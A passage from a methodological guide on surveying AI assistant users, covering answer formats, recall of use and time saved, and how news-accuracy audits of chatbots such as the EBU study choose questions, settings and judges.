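If a researcher wants to report what share of users care about privacy, forced choice is safer than a list, because people leave some reasons that apply to them unticked, which lowers each reason's share by a different amount. If only the ranking of the reasons matters, a list is usually good enough, unless two reasons are within a few points of each other or one of them is vague.

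Forced choice takes longer than ticking. The students needed 13 or 14 seconds to tick options in a list of 14, and between 42 and 55 seconds to answer yes or no to all 14. Somebody rating three assistants would spend an extra minute and a half to two minutes on the reasons alone. That may be too much in a questionnaire as long as the one in *Beyond Benchmarks*. Forced choice is worth the extra time for the question about which assistants people use, because a missed tick there removes the person from every later question about that assistant.

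Researchers who can't decide can test both formats on random halves of a pilot sample. Both halves see one option that is true of everyone and one that is true of nobody, such as having used an assistant that doesn't exist. The share of people who don't choose the first option is the format's rate of missed true answers (*m*), and the share who choose the second is its rate of false yeses (*f*). If an option is true of a share *p* of people, the survey will measure *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

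Suppose the tick list misses 7% of true answers and collects 1% false ones, while forced choice misses 1% and collects 4%.

| True share | Tick list measures | Forced choice measures |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28.6% | 32.5% |
| 80% | 74.6% | 80.0% |

With these invented error rates, the list is more accurate for the less common option, and forced choice is more accurate for the common one. The calculation assumes that people make errors at the same rates on every option. They probably make more on vague options, so the calculation is a better guide to questions about which assistants people use than to questions about why they use them.

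### Why people took up ChatGPT

In its September 2025 survey, Which? asked users of each AI search tool to choose their reasons for starting to use it from a list. The most common reason for every tool was that it was free. Among ChatGPT's users, 46% chose "well known" and 37% said they were curious. Among Copilot's users, 34% said they had first used it at work, and about a quarter of Gemini's and Meta AI's users said it was the default in an app they already had. The quality of the search results never ranked near the top. The share of users who chose it ranged from 19% for Meta AI to 29% for the Chinese assistant DeepSeek, and was 28% for ChatGPT.

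Which? asked why people took up a tool, and people can't judge an assistant's answers before they have seen any. Fame, curiosity and price were therefore likely to come first, and quality's low ranking doesn't show that it matters little to most people. If Which? had asked why people still use ChatGPT, quality might have ranked much higher.

The format of the question and the order of its options could also have lowered the figure for quality. People could tick several reasons, so some probably missed a few. Adding Pew's average gap of 8 points would raise quality only to 36% for ChatGPT, still below "well known". But the gap could be larger for quality, because it is a vague judgement, unlike the fact of being the default in an app. Which?'s account of the question doesn't mention the order of the options. If "well known" was always near the top and quality near the bottom, an advantage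 like the 15 points on Pew's list of traits would explain most of the 18-point difference between them.

"It's free" and "it's good" are also different kinds of reasons. ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Meta AI all have free versions, so price can explain why someone uses one of them instead of a paid product, but not why they picked ChatGPT over Gemini. Millions of people might rule out anything that costs money and then choose the best of what remains. Most of them would tick "free", and a list can't show that they chose among the free assistants based on quality.

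Comparing one option across the tools is safer, because they all had the same format. ChatGPT's lead over Meta AI on quality, 28% to 19%, is too large to be chance. Copilot's figure was 20%, although its users trusted it about as much as ChatGPT's users trusted ChatGPT. Many of them started using Copilot at work, so they could have come to trust its answers without having chosen it for their quality.

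#### How far to believe a stated reason

People can report some reasons more accurately than others. A Copilot user knows whether they used it at work before using it at home, and their employer could confirm it. But they can only guess whether they would have started using it at home without having used it at work, and most people have never thought about it. Smyth and colleagues found that students took an average of 42 seconds to answer opinion questions and 23 seconds to answer questions about facts and behaviour, which fits the idea that people often work out an opinion only when asked.

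When people work out an answer on the spot, they draw on how they feel now. Marta may have installed her assistant because her sister mentioned it, but after a year of pleasant answers she could tick "quality of results" because she likes it today. Similarly, people who are asked how their attitude changed often report their current attitude instead. Stated reasons can therefore overstate how much quality mattered as well as understate it.

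A choice experiment infers people's reasons from their choices instead of asking for them. The researcher shows people pairs of imaginary assistants, randomly varying how much each one costs, how often it makes errors and how well known it is, and asks which they would use. If cutting the error rate from 20% to 10% leads more people to choose an assistant than making it free does, quality matters more than price, even if people would have ticked price as their reason. The choices are still hypothetical, and people may care more about errors when they see the error rate on the screen than they do in daily life.

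### What frustrates programmers

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys its readers and other developers every year. Stack Overflow (2025) listed frustrations with AI tools and asked people to select all that apply, and 31,476 people answered. Our World in Data notes that anyone can take part and that Stack Overflow advertises the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so the results describe only the developers who chose to answer.

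| Option | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite | 66% |
| Debugging AI-generated code is more time-consuming | 45.2% |
| I don't use AI tools regularly | 23.5% |
| I've become less confident in my own problem-solving | 20% |
| It's hard to understand how or why the code works | 16.3% |
| Other (write in) | 11.6% |
| I haven't encountered any problems | 4% |

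The third option isn't a frustration. It lets people who rarely use AI answer a question that a filter should have stopped them from seeing, and it leaves the base for the percentages unclear. The share of regular users frustrated by "almost right" answers could be anywhere from 56%, if everyone who ticked the third option also ticked "almost right", to 86%, if none of them did. Stack Overflow could calculate the exact share from its record of what each person ticked.

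The second option describes debugging AI-generated code as more time-consuming without giving the comparison. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* took it to mean more time than people expected, but a respondent could as easily have compared it with debugging their own code. Stack Overflow itself mixed up the results in its announcement of the survey, *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), which called "almost right" the number-one frustration but gave it 45%, and gave 66% for spending more time on fixes.

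The list also lacked cost, privacy and security. Elsewhere in the survey, 81% agreed that they had concerns about the security and privacy of data when using AI agents, and 53% agreed that the cost of some agent platforms was a barrier. People agree with such statements more readily than they tick options, so these figures aren't comparable with the 66%. But because privacy wasn't on the list, the survey can't show that near-misses frustrate developers more than privacy does. About 3,650 people wrote in something else.

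The 66% shouldn't be applied to other users either. A programmer finds out that code is almost right when it fails to run or fails a test. Marta's tax answer was almost right too, but she hadn't noticed the error and would have ticked "I haven't encountered any problems".

### One list, two headlines

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 users of an assistant why they use it and gets these results from a tick list.

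| Reason | People who ticked it |
|---|---|
| It's free | 500 |
| It's well known | 420 |
| It explains things clearly | 300 |
| Its answers are accurate | 260 |
| It was already on my phone | 240 |
| Its information is up to date | 180 |

One newspaper prints "Price beats accuracy: half of users choose AI because it's free, a quarter because it's right". The company that makes the assistant uses the same survey responses but counts everyone who ticked at least one of the three options about the assistant's answers. Many people ticked two or three, so the 740 ticks come from 580 people. The company claims in its press release that "Quality is the number-one reason people choose us", at 58%.

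Both headlines match the data because the list splits quality into three options and gives price only one. Quality therefore looks weak when its options are counted separately and strong when they are counted together. A rival could group "free" with "already on my phone" as convenience, find that 610 people ticked at least one of the two, and rank convenience first again.

The pollster could have prevented much of this by deciding on the groups before seeing the results and publishing them with the list. Asking a second question about which of the ticked reasons mattered most would also have helped, since each person would then count once. Pew measured the strength of reasons differently, by asking people who don't use chatbots whether each possible reason was a major or a minor one. A tick list would have shown only how many people chose each reason, not how much it mattered to them.

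### Options, order, "other" and "none of these"

Each option should contain one idea, so "fast and accurate" should be split in two. It should use words that respondents used in interviews or a pilot. Options should also be about equally broad. "Good answers" will get more ticks than "cites its sources" simply because it covers more. A researcher who plans to compare two themes, such as price and quality, should give them the same number of options.

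When a survey changes its answer options, its results can no longer be compared with earlier ones. In 2025, 33% of Stack Overflow's respondents trusted the accuracy of AI output and 46% distrusted it. Stack Overflow (2026) replaced the answers with six new ones, four of which begin with "I trust it" and add a condition or a limit. It reported that 87% had some trust, "a huge increase" from the year before. More than half of that 87% had picked "I trust it when I can easily verify the output", which plenty of people who distrusted AI in 2025 could have accepted. Changing the format also prevents comparison, so Lewis and Sauro, in *Comparing Select-All-That-Apply with Two Yes/No Item Formats*, advise researchers to report which format they used and not to compare results from tick lists with results from yes-or-no questions.

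The software should shuffle the options separately for each respondent. Shuffling doesn't make people read more carefully, so they will still miss some reasons that apply to them, but the misses will no longer fall mainly on whichever option the researcher put last. "Other" and "none of these" should stay at the bottom, since they make sense only after the rest.

An "Other" option needs a text box, and someone has to read the answers. If several people in a pilot write in the same reason, it belongs on the list. Once the survey is running, write-ins undercount a reason, because many people who would have ticked it won't bother to type it. A reason that 3% write in may therefore matter to more people than one that 15% tick.

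A "None of these" option separates people to whom no reason applies from people who skipped the question. The software should clear the other ticks when someone chooses it, or prevent people from ticking it alongside a reason. Few people will choose it if the earlier filters worked (1% did in Pew's 2018 experiment). A much larger share in a pilot suggests that the list lacks a common reason or that the question is reaching people who have never used the assistant.

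## Asking people to remember how they used an assistant

Surveys of AI assistants usually ask how often people use them, what for, and how much time they save. Even though these questions are about facts, respondents answer from memory, and their answers often don't match chat histories or stopwatch timings. These errors also affect the satisfaction results, because pollsters use the answers to decide who counts as a user and which questions each person gets, and to compare how satisfied frequent and occasional users are.

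### Counting, estimating and guessing

Suppose a pollster asks Marta how many times she used her assistant in the past month. If she used it three times, for a tax question, a letter to the school and a recipe, she can count them. If she uses it most days, she can't recall every occasion, so she estimates from habit, perhaps "twice a day on workdays, so about 40". This estimate leaves out the week she was ill and the quick questions she typed while cooking. If she has no clear idea of her habit, she can assume that the middle answer option is normal and guess whether she is above or below it.

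Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* that frequent, routine behaviour is the hardest to recall. Digital media use is even harder to recall because it happens in many short bursts, often while people are doing something else. Much assistant use follows the same pattern.

The answer options can strongly affect how much use people report. In a German experiment published in 1985, the psychologist Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people how much television they watched each day. When the options ended at "more than two and a half hours", 16% of people chose that option. When the options began at "up to two and a half hours", which made that amount look small, 37.5% reported watching more.

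In February 2026, Pew Research Center gave chatbot users five options for how often they use chatbots: almost constantly, several times a day, about once a day, several times a week, and less often. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe every Sunday belongs in the lowest group, along with someone who uses one twice a year. Being in that group may make both feel unusual, so some weekly users may have chosen a higher option. Adding "about once a week" and "about once a month" would put weekly users near the middle of the list. Asking for a number avoids the problem, though people tend to give round numbers.

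### How far back to ask

People can count the days they used an assistant if the survey asks about a short period. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), a study of AI-assisted writing, asked 647 people in the United States on how many days of the past two weeks they had used AI chatbots, and on how many they had used them to write or edit messages they sent to someone else. In November 2024, 45.7% had used chatbots for such messages at least once in that period. The average was 2.25 days and the median was zero.

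Such figures are useful for estimating total use. An average of 2.25 days in 14 means that about 16% of the sample used a chatbot for a message on a typical day. But they describe individuals poorly, because the 54% who answered zero include people who last did it three weeks ago as well as people who never have. A researcher who wants to compare users with non-users needs a longer period or a second question.

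Surveys that ask about a short period also miss rare uses. If one user in ten asks an assistant about tax once a year, a survey of 1,000 users about the past week will find around two of them, or more just before the filing deadline. Two people are too few for a reliable satisfaction score.

People forget more when a survey question covers a longer period. *Beyond Benchmarks* asked which assistants people had actively used in the past six months, which most people can answer because it only takes a short list of names. A daily user could not have accurately recalled how many times they had used each one, because they would have had to think back over about 180 days.

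People misdate events too, and may remember a striking one as more recent than it was. Someone whose assistant invented a court case ten weeks ago might report it when asked about the past two months. A two-week error affects answers about the past month much more than answers about the past year, so the shortest period isn't always the most accurate. Giving people a date, such as "since 1 November", helps them place events.

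People answer differently when asked about "the past seven days" than when asked about "a typical week." The first wording encourages them to count, while the second encourages them to estimate from habit, which may lead them to describe the week they think they should have.

### Pew's broken trend

Changing the tense of a question that has no reference period causes problems. When Pew replaced "Have you ever used" an AI chatbot (August 2024) with "Do you ever use" one (February 2026), it could no longer compare the results directly, and it routed lapsed users to different follow-up questions.

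Subtracting the 33% who said yes in 2024 from the 49% in 2026 therefore doesn't measure growth in either current use or ever having used a chatbot, but the two figures still put limits on both. Everyone who uses chatbots now has used one at some time, so at least 49% had *ever* used one by 2026. For the same reason, the share who *currently* used one in 2024 can't have been far above 33%.

Pew's 2024 filter left out the 28% of adults who had never heard of chatbots, some of whom may have used one without knowing the term. If a tenth of them had, the 2024 figure would rise to about 36%, and current use would still have grown by at least 13 points. If instead a fifth of the 33% who reported ever having used a chatbot had already stopped, as YouGov's British figures for generative AI suggest might be typical, current use in 2024 was about 26% and the growth was 23 points. The data support the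 claim that use rose by well over ten points in eighteen months, but not that it rose by half.

This reasoning assumes that people notice the tense. Someone who tried ChatGPT once may answer "yes, I do" to the new question. If most people understand the two questions the same way, the 16-point difference is close to a fair comparison.

Pew's ChatGPT figures stop being comparable at the same point. The share who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18% in July 2023 to 23% in early 2024 and 34% in early 2025, but the 44% for February 2026 isn't comparable because it comes from a list of chatbots that people "ever use". Pew also asked a broader question, before and after the break, about how often people think they interact with AI of any kind. The share answering several times a day or more rose from 27% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025 and 36% in February 2026. That question covers far more than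 chatbots, but the rise supports the view that the growth is real.

Pew could have preserved the trend by asking a random half of its 5,119 respondents the old question and the other half the new one. The difference between the halves would have measured the effect of the new wording to within about three points.

### Checking memory against logs

Parry and colleagues combined all the studies they could find that had both asked people about their use of digital media and logged it. Across the 66 comparisons from 44 studies in their main analysis, the average correlation between reported and logged use was 0.38, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

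A correlation of 0.38 between reported and logged use means that self-reports put many people in the wrong group. If both measures followed a bell curve, only about 62% of the people who reported above-average use would have above-average use in the logs, compared with 50% by chance. In the Which? survey, which grouped people by self-reported use, 64% of frequent users of AI search trusted it, against 31% of less frequent users. If people are misplaced at random, the true gap is wider than 33 points, but it may be narrower if people who trust a tool tend to overstate how much they use it.

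Averages were no more accurate than individual answers. The average self-report came within 5% of the logged average in only 3 of 49 comparisons. Of the other 46, half were too high and half too low, so a pollster can't correct the answers with a fixed adjustment such as adding 20%.

These studies predate ChatGPT, and nearly all concerned phones or social media. The logs also have faults. They may count an app running in the background as use or miss a second device, and people may behave differently because they know someone is watching. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from the logs, though Parry and colleagues think logs are the better measure.

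#### Ninety days of browsing

A 2025 study did the same check for AI (Dolan, 2025, *Most people rarely use AI*). Emily McKinley of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues collected up to 90 days of web history from 499 students and 455 other adults, more than 14 million visits in all, and counted visits to a list of well-known AI sites. These sites made up 1% of the students' visits and 0.44% of the other adults'. The adults also estimated how often they used AI, and their estimates correlated moderately with their browsing, though Dolan doesn't give the coefficient.

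The records cover only Google Chrome, so they miss phone apps and every other browser. Someone who uses ChatGPT only on a phone would look like a non-user who overstates their use. Counting visits may also understate AI use, because an hour-long conversation can take place on a single page, while ten minutes of shopping can produce thirty visits. The low percentages are weak evidence that people rarely used AI, even in 2025, and part of the mismatch with self-reports comes from use the records missed.

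*Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compares survey answers with donated ChatGPT histories, but only at the group level, so it can't show whether any one person remembered correctly. As groups, people gave a workable picture of how much they used ChatGPT, though their answers tended to miss short, one-line and technical exchanges.

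#### The uses people leave out

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, matched each person's answers to that person's own history. They studied whether people with personal questions, such as whether to quit a job, ask AI for a verdict or for help in reaching their own. They defined four uses of each kind, such as "Decide what I should do" for a verdict and "Help me think through possible options or next steps" for help.

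Participants first marked which of the eight kinds of personal questions they had asked in the past six months and ranked them by frequency. They then exported their ChatGPT or Claude history and uploaded it to a tool, in which an AI model labelled each message. This method is called data donation, because users hand over records that a company holds about them. The researchers kept only the labels, and participants could look at the file before sending it. The 52 people who finished had sent 140,834 messages, of which 30,645 were personal questions of these kinds.

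Only 12 of the 52 people correctly named their most frequent use. When asking for a verdict was among someone's three most frequent uses, they ranked it in the bottom three or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for asking for help. Cheng and colleagues got the same percentages when they counted only the past six months of messages, so the difference doesn't come from comparing a six-month memory with a four-year record.

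Forgetting alone wouldn't produce such a lopsided result. People probably prefer to think they work things out themselves, and several participants were uncomfortable when they saw their report. One wrote that they "felt a little gross" about how often they had asked the AI what to do.

But some of the gap may come from the labels. Two researchers checked 219 messages and agreed with the model's labels on 72% and 74% of them. The model did worst on requests to interpret a situation or somebody's behaviour, which count as verdict-seeking. Of 30 messages with that label, one researcher would have put 12 outside the verdict group and the other 9. If the model labels too many messages as verdict-seeking, people will seem to under-report it. Nearly all participants accepted their report as accurate, but they had just read it, and few people keep their own count to compare it with.

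The histories are also incomplete. They cover one company's assistant, while many people use several, and participants could have left conversations out. The 52 participants were also regular users, each with more than 50 conversations.

A trust survey could miss a large share of the people who seek an assistant's advice on personal decisions if it asks "How far do you trust its advice on personal decisions?" only of those who say they seek it. Showing everyone the question, with an option for "I have never asked for this", would catch some of them.

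### Remembering the time saved

"How much time does it save you?" is harder to answer than "How often do you use it?" because respondents have to compare how long a task took with the assistant to how long it would have taken without it. They can't remember the second time because they didn't do the task that way.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared people's stated preference for using AI with actual use in three experiments with 2,691 people. The tasks were small, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. One group said how they would prefer to do each task and chose AI for 33% of the tasks. A separate group did the tasks with a chatbot available and used it for 47%. On the easier tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%.

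Another group predicted that AI would save 55.7 seconds per task. When other people did the tasks, AI saved them 7.5 seconds, a saving small enough to be due to chance.

| Time per task | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |

People knew roughly how long the work took them but were wrong about the assistant, probably because they forgot their own part of the work. On average, they spent longer writing the prompt than dealing with the reply. On the easier tasks, they were 10 seconds slower with AI than without it.

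These comparisons set one group's predictions against another group's behaviour, so they don't measure memory. But a survey respondent who estimates how much time AI typically saves has to make much the same calculation. Experience didn't seem to help, at least within one session. Yu and colleagues had some people use AI first, and those people then chose it more often (44.5% of tasks against 27.7%) and believed more strongly that it was faster. The tasks all take under five minutes, so the result may not hold for a report that takes a day.

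#### The developers who thought they were faster

The best-known test of how accurately people remember the time AI saved them on longer work comes from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source programmers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the programmers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

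*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Its estimates no longer show a slowdown. AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18% for the ten programmers who returned from the first trial and by 4% for the newcomers. Both results are compatible with no effect, since the ranges run from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning programmers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the newcomers.

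Becker and colleagues think these estimates are too low. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did join withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it. The trial therefore missed the people and tasks that AI probably helped most.

In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program using one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, which found that the company was improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. Skilled programmers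 who say in late 2026 that AI makes them faster are very probably right.

The 2025 trial is still relevant evidence on how much faster people work with AI. METR (2026) says it knows of no other study that collected both survey answers and experimental results from the same people about the same gain in speed. People can be right that AI helps them and still greatly overestimate how much.

#### Speed and value

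Some of the difference comes from how the question is worded. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and PhD students. They reported a median gain of three times when asked about speed, but medians of between 1.4 and 2 times when asked in three different ways about the value of their work.

A person can honestly report both that AI made a task much faster and that it saved them no time. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in an hour, which would have taken two days by hand. If the researcher would never have made the chart without AI, then AI saved no time. The researcher gained a chart, which may or may not be worth having.

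METR's value questions sound odd but are more precise. For example, METR asked people how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The answers still didn't fully agree with each other. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two measures. It could see public results from two of them and judged that both had overstated the change.

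METR's staff, who know the result of the 2025 trial well, reported smaller gains than any other group. They may be better judges, or they may have learned which answer to expect. Respondents also remembered a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, around the time the programmers in the trial were working more slowly with AI. The two groups were mostly different people doing different work, but a survey would probably not have revealed the slowdown.

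#### Twenty-six minutes a day

The UK government's trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs, relied on such estimates. In late 2024, about 20,000 civil servants used it for three months and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of a working day.

Participants estimated the 26 minutes themselves without being timed, and no group worked without Copilot for comparison. Some will have counted minutes "saved" on meeting notes they would never have written, and others may have left out the time they spent correcting drafts. The figure shows that users felt helped, which is useful evidence of satisfaction, but as a measure of time saved it could be much too high or much too low. The direction of the error depends on people's habits and tasks, so the programmers' 40-point error can't be used to correct it.

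Users in a smaller trial at the Department for Business and Trade also reported saving time. The evaluators found no robust evidence that this had made the department more productive, although they had collected little data on productivity.

It helps to ask people about details they can remember instead of something they have to imagine. For example, a survey can ask about the last document someone drafted with Copilot, how long it took, and whether they would have written it otherwise. METR also recommends asking managers, who may be less attached to the answer than the people doing the work.

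### Instruments that rely less on memory

Researchers can avoid relying on people's memory of long periods by asking them at the moment of use. *How Are People Using AI Daily?* (Brown, 2026) describes how the research company Dscout stopped more than 2,000 people as they arrived at ChatGPT or Gemini and asked what they were doing. Dscout also asked how they would have done the task before AI, which is easier to answer about the task at hand than about a month of tasks.

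Surveying people as they open an assistant samples visits rather than people. Someone who opens ChatGPT 20 times a week is 20 times as likely to be surveyed as someone who opens it once, so heavy users will dominate the results unless the researcher gives each of their answers less weight. The question also interrupts people, which puts some of them off, and it comes before they can judge the assistant's answer. A second question a few days later would measure satisfaction better, but some people would drop out in between.

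In a diary study, people write down each use of the assistant, or fill in a short form every evening for a week. A day is short enough for them to count their uses rather than estimate. But diaries are tiresome, some people fill in Monday to Thursday on Friday, and writing down every question may make people ask fewer. One week is also a poor guide to use at other times of year, such as tax season.

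Logs need no effort from the user. AI companies have complete logs for their own products, and OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab linked some to survey answers. Outside researchers mostly have to rely on browser histories, which have gaps. Logs also can't show what the user did next or how long the job took. Programmers told Becker and colleagues that they struggled to report their hours when an AI agent was working on one task while they did another, and a log of messages wouldn't show how many hours they worked either.

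Donated chat histories let outsiders read the actual conversations and could also help an auditor choose realistic questions, but they are hard to collect. Of the 932 people who started the study by Cheng and colleagues, 139 qualified and 52 finished. At that rate, getting 1,000 donors would require recruiting nearly 18,000 people. In *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*, Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,590 people, paid up to $16 for TikTok histories, and ended with 107 usable ones.

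The people who remain are usually established users, partly by design. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Whether donors differ from similar people who decline seems to depend on how private the chats are. Sehgal and colleagues found that donors and non-donors in their group of established ChatGPT users had conversations at almost the same rate, about one every four days. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the 237 people who donated their Character.AI chats had used the service for longer and confided more in it than those who didn't.

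Few pollsters can afford to collect chat histories from everyone they survey. They can instead ask the whole sample a short question with a countable answer, invite a random few hundred respondents to donate their histories, and compare those histories with the donors' answers to estimate how far off the answers are. The estimate will be unreliable if most of the people invited refuse, so pollsters should publish how many did.

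## How an accuracy audit is run

The percentage an accuracy audit produces depends on which questions the auditor asked, which version of the assistant answered them, and what the judges counted as an error.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is one of the largest audits so far. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, organised it with the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. A total of 271 journalists from these broadcasters marked about 3,000 answers and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them.

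### Choosing the questions

The EBU and the BBC started with questions that their audiences had typed into search engines. They picked 30, including "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" They chose the questions on which the most broadcasters had published something an assistant could use as a source, regardless of difficulty. Most of the broadcasters then translated the questions.

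The organisers had to settle the list of questions well in advance, so it contained few stories that were still breaking, which assistants are known to handle badly. The mix of questions strongly affects the result. Judges found significant issues, not counting sourcing, in 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and in 9% of answers about how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup. An auditor who asked 30 questions like the second could have published a figure about a fifth as high as one who asked 30 like the first.

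Some auditors try to provoke mistakes. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026), the US radio network NPR and the rating company NewsGuard built questions from false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. Which? planted a mistake in one of its 2025 questions, asking how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for ISAs, which are tax-free savings accounts. The real allowance was £20,000, and neither ChatGPT nor Copilot noticed. Real users make such mistakes too, so a few of these questions belong in any audit, but a test full of them is a poor measure of everyday accuracy.

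Software can write far more test questions than people can. The Open Data Institute (ODI) generated over 22,000 question-and-answer pairs from the UK government's website and tested 11 models on them. A model may have already seen the answers in its training data. To avoid this, *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, a 2026 audit of three consumer chatbots, took its questions from medical reviews published after the models' training data ended.

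### Versions, settings and clean accounts

The EBU used the free versions with their default settings, because most people probably use those. For ChatGPT this meant GPT-4o, but OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default by the time the results came out in October 2025. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 45% figure, which by then described year-old products.

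Two products from one company can also give different answers to the same questions, as Which? found with Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews in its search results. Settings can affect the answers too. After a later Which? test, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given different results in OpenAI's own tests with web search on. Testing the default settings is fair to users who never change them, but the auditor should report whether search was on.

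NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* lists other things that change an assistant's answers, including the user's location, language, subscription and earlier conversations. The EBU therefore had the broadcasters start a new chat for every question. Which? researchers went further in 2025, using a clean browser on a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) and resetting the machine to the same starting point between runs.

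The EBU's test differed from ordinary use in two ways. Many broadcasters normally block assistants from reading their websites but lifted the blocks for the test, which probably helped the assistants. The broadcasters also began each question with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible". Gemini often responded with phrases like "according to RTVE" but gave no link to RTVE, the Spanish broadcaster. Judges found unsupported or uncheckable claims about sources in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. The EBU thinks the instruction may have caused this. If so, Gemini would do better with ordinary users, because few of them write such instructions.

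An assistant can also answer the same question differently on different days. If it gets a question right 70% of the time, a single run will make it look as if it always gets that question right or always gets it wrong. The chatbot audit based on medical reviews ran each question four times. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes asking leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks.

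### Judges and their marking scheme

The EBU removed the assistants' names before the journalists saw the answers, so that nobody could mark ChatGPT up or down because of its reputation. Hiding names works only partly if an assistant has a recognisable style. Copilot gave the shortest answers, and the German broadcaster ARD remarked that Gemini's changing citation formats stood out.

Hiding names also can't remove a judge's stake in the overall result. Broadcasters compete with assistants for audiences, and one participant, CBC/Radio-Canada, was suing OpenAI over copyright. The journalists may well have marked fairly. The auditors could have checked by mixing in answers written by people and seeing whether the journalists were equally strict with those.

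Judges need a rubric, a written scheme that defines each mark. The EBU's rubric covered accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, context, and editorialisation, meaning opinions the assistant added that readers might attribute to the broadcaster. For each, a journalist could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it "could materially mislead the reader". Judges had to go by the facts on the day of the answer, so later news couldn't make a right answer wrong.

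#### Do the judges agree?

Two careful journalists can disagree about whether an error would mislead somebody. An auditor can measure this by having two people mark the same answers separately, but the raw percentage on which they agree overstates their consistency because some agreement happens by chance. If each judge flagged 20% of answers at random, they would still agree on 68%, because both would flag 4% and neither would flag 64%. Judges who flag at that rate and agree on 86% have covered 18 of the 32 points between chance and perfect agreement, or 56%. Statisticians call this share Cohen's kappa.

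The EBU publishes no figure for agreement between its journalists, but it briefed them with examples and had project teams check every significant issue for evidence and correct classification. It doesn't describe a similar check of answers marked "no issues", so its checks were probably better at removing false alarms than at finding errors the journalists had missed.

The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters. Each broadcaster marked only about 120 answers to the shared questions, but chance can't explain a gap that wide. The assistants may be worse in some languages, or some newsrooms may be stricter. Language isn't the whole explanation, because the BBC and the German broadcaster DW both asked their questions in English and still got different results. The BBC found significant issues in 37% of answers, while *AI chatbots fail at accurate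 news, major study reveals* (2025) gives 53% for DW. The comparison isn't exact, because the BBC's figure includes some extra questions and each newsroom asked the assistants for its own sources. Having the two newsrooms mark each other's answers would show how much of the gap comes from the judges.

AI judges are cheaper than journalists, but their verdicts also need checking. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes adjusting AI judges until they agreed with an expert consensus 86% of the time. These judges then found at least one factual error in about 30% of answers to news questions. If each verdict was a simple yes or no and the judges disagreed with the experts on 14% of these answers, the experts' own figure could be from 16% to 44%.

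### What counts as significant

The headline figure from the EBU's data depends on which problems are counted. Judges found some issue in 81% of answers and a significant one in 45%. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy, at 20%. The accuracy figure includes misquotations, and falls to 17% without them, based on the published counts.

| Share of answers with | All | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
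|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any significant issue | 45% | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% |
| A significant sourcing issue | 31% | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% |
| A significant inaccuracy, leaving out misquotations | 17% | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| An inaccuracy of any size, leaving out misquotations | 48% | 51% | 45% | 50% | 46% |

Gemini looks by far the worst in the first row and the best in the third. This is mostly because the rubric counted an answer with no link to a specific page as having a significant sourcing issue, even if every fact was right. Gemini gave no such link in 42% of its answers. Journalists have good reason to be strict about this, since readers can't check a claim without a source, but someone who only wants to know who the Pope is may not care. Without Gemini, the share of answers with a significant issue falls from 45% to 34%.

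DW wrote that the assistants "misrepresent news content 45% of the time", which is too strong because the 45% includes accurate answers with missing links. The best figure for how often the assistants got an important fact or quotation wrong is 20%.

### The BBC's two rounds

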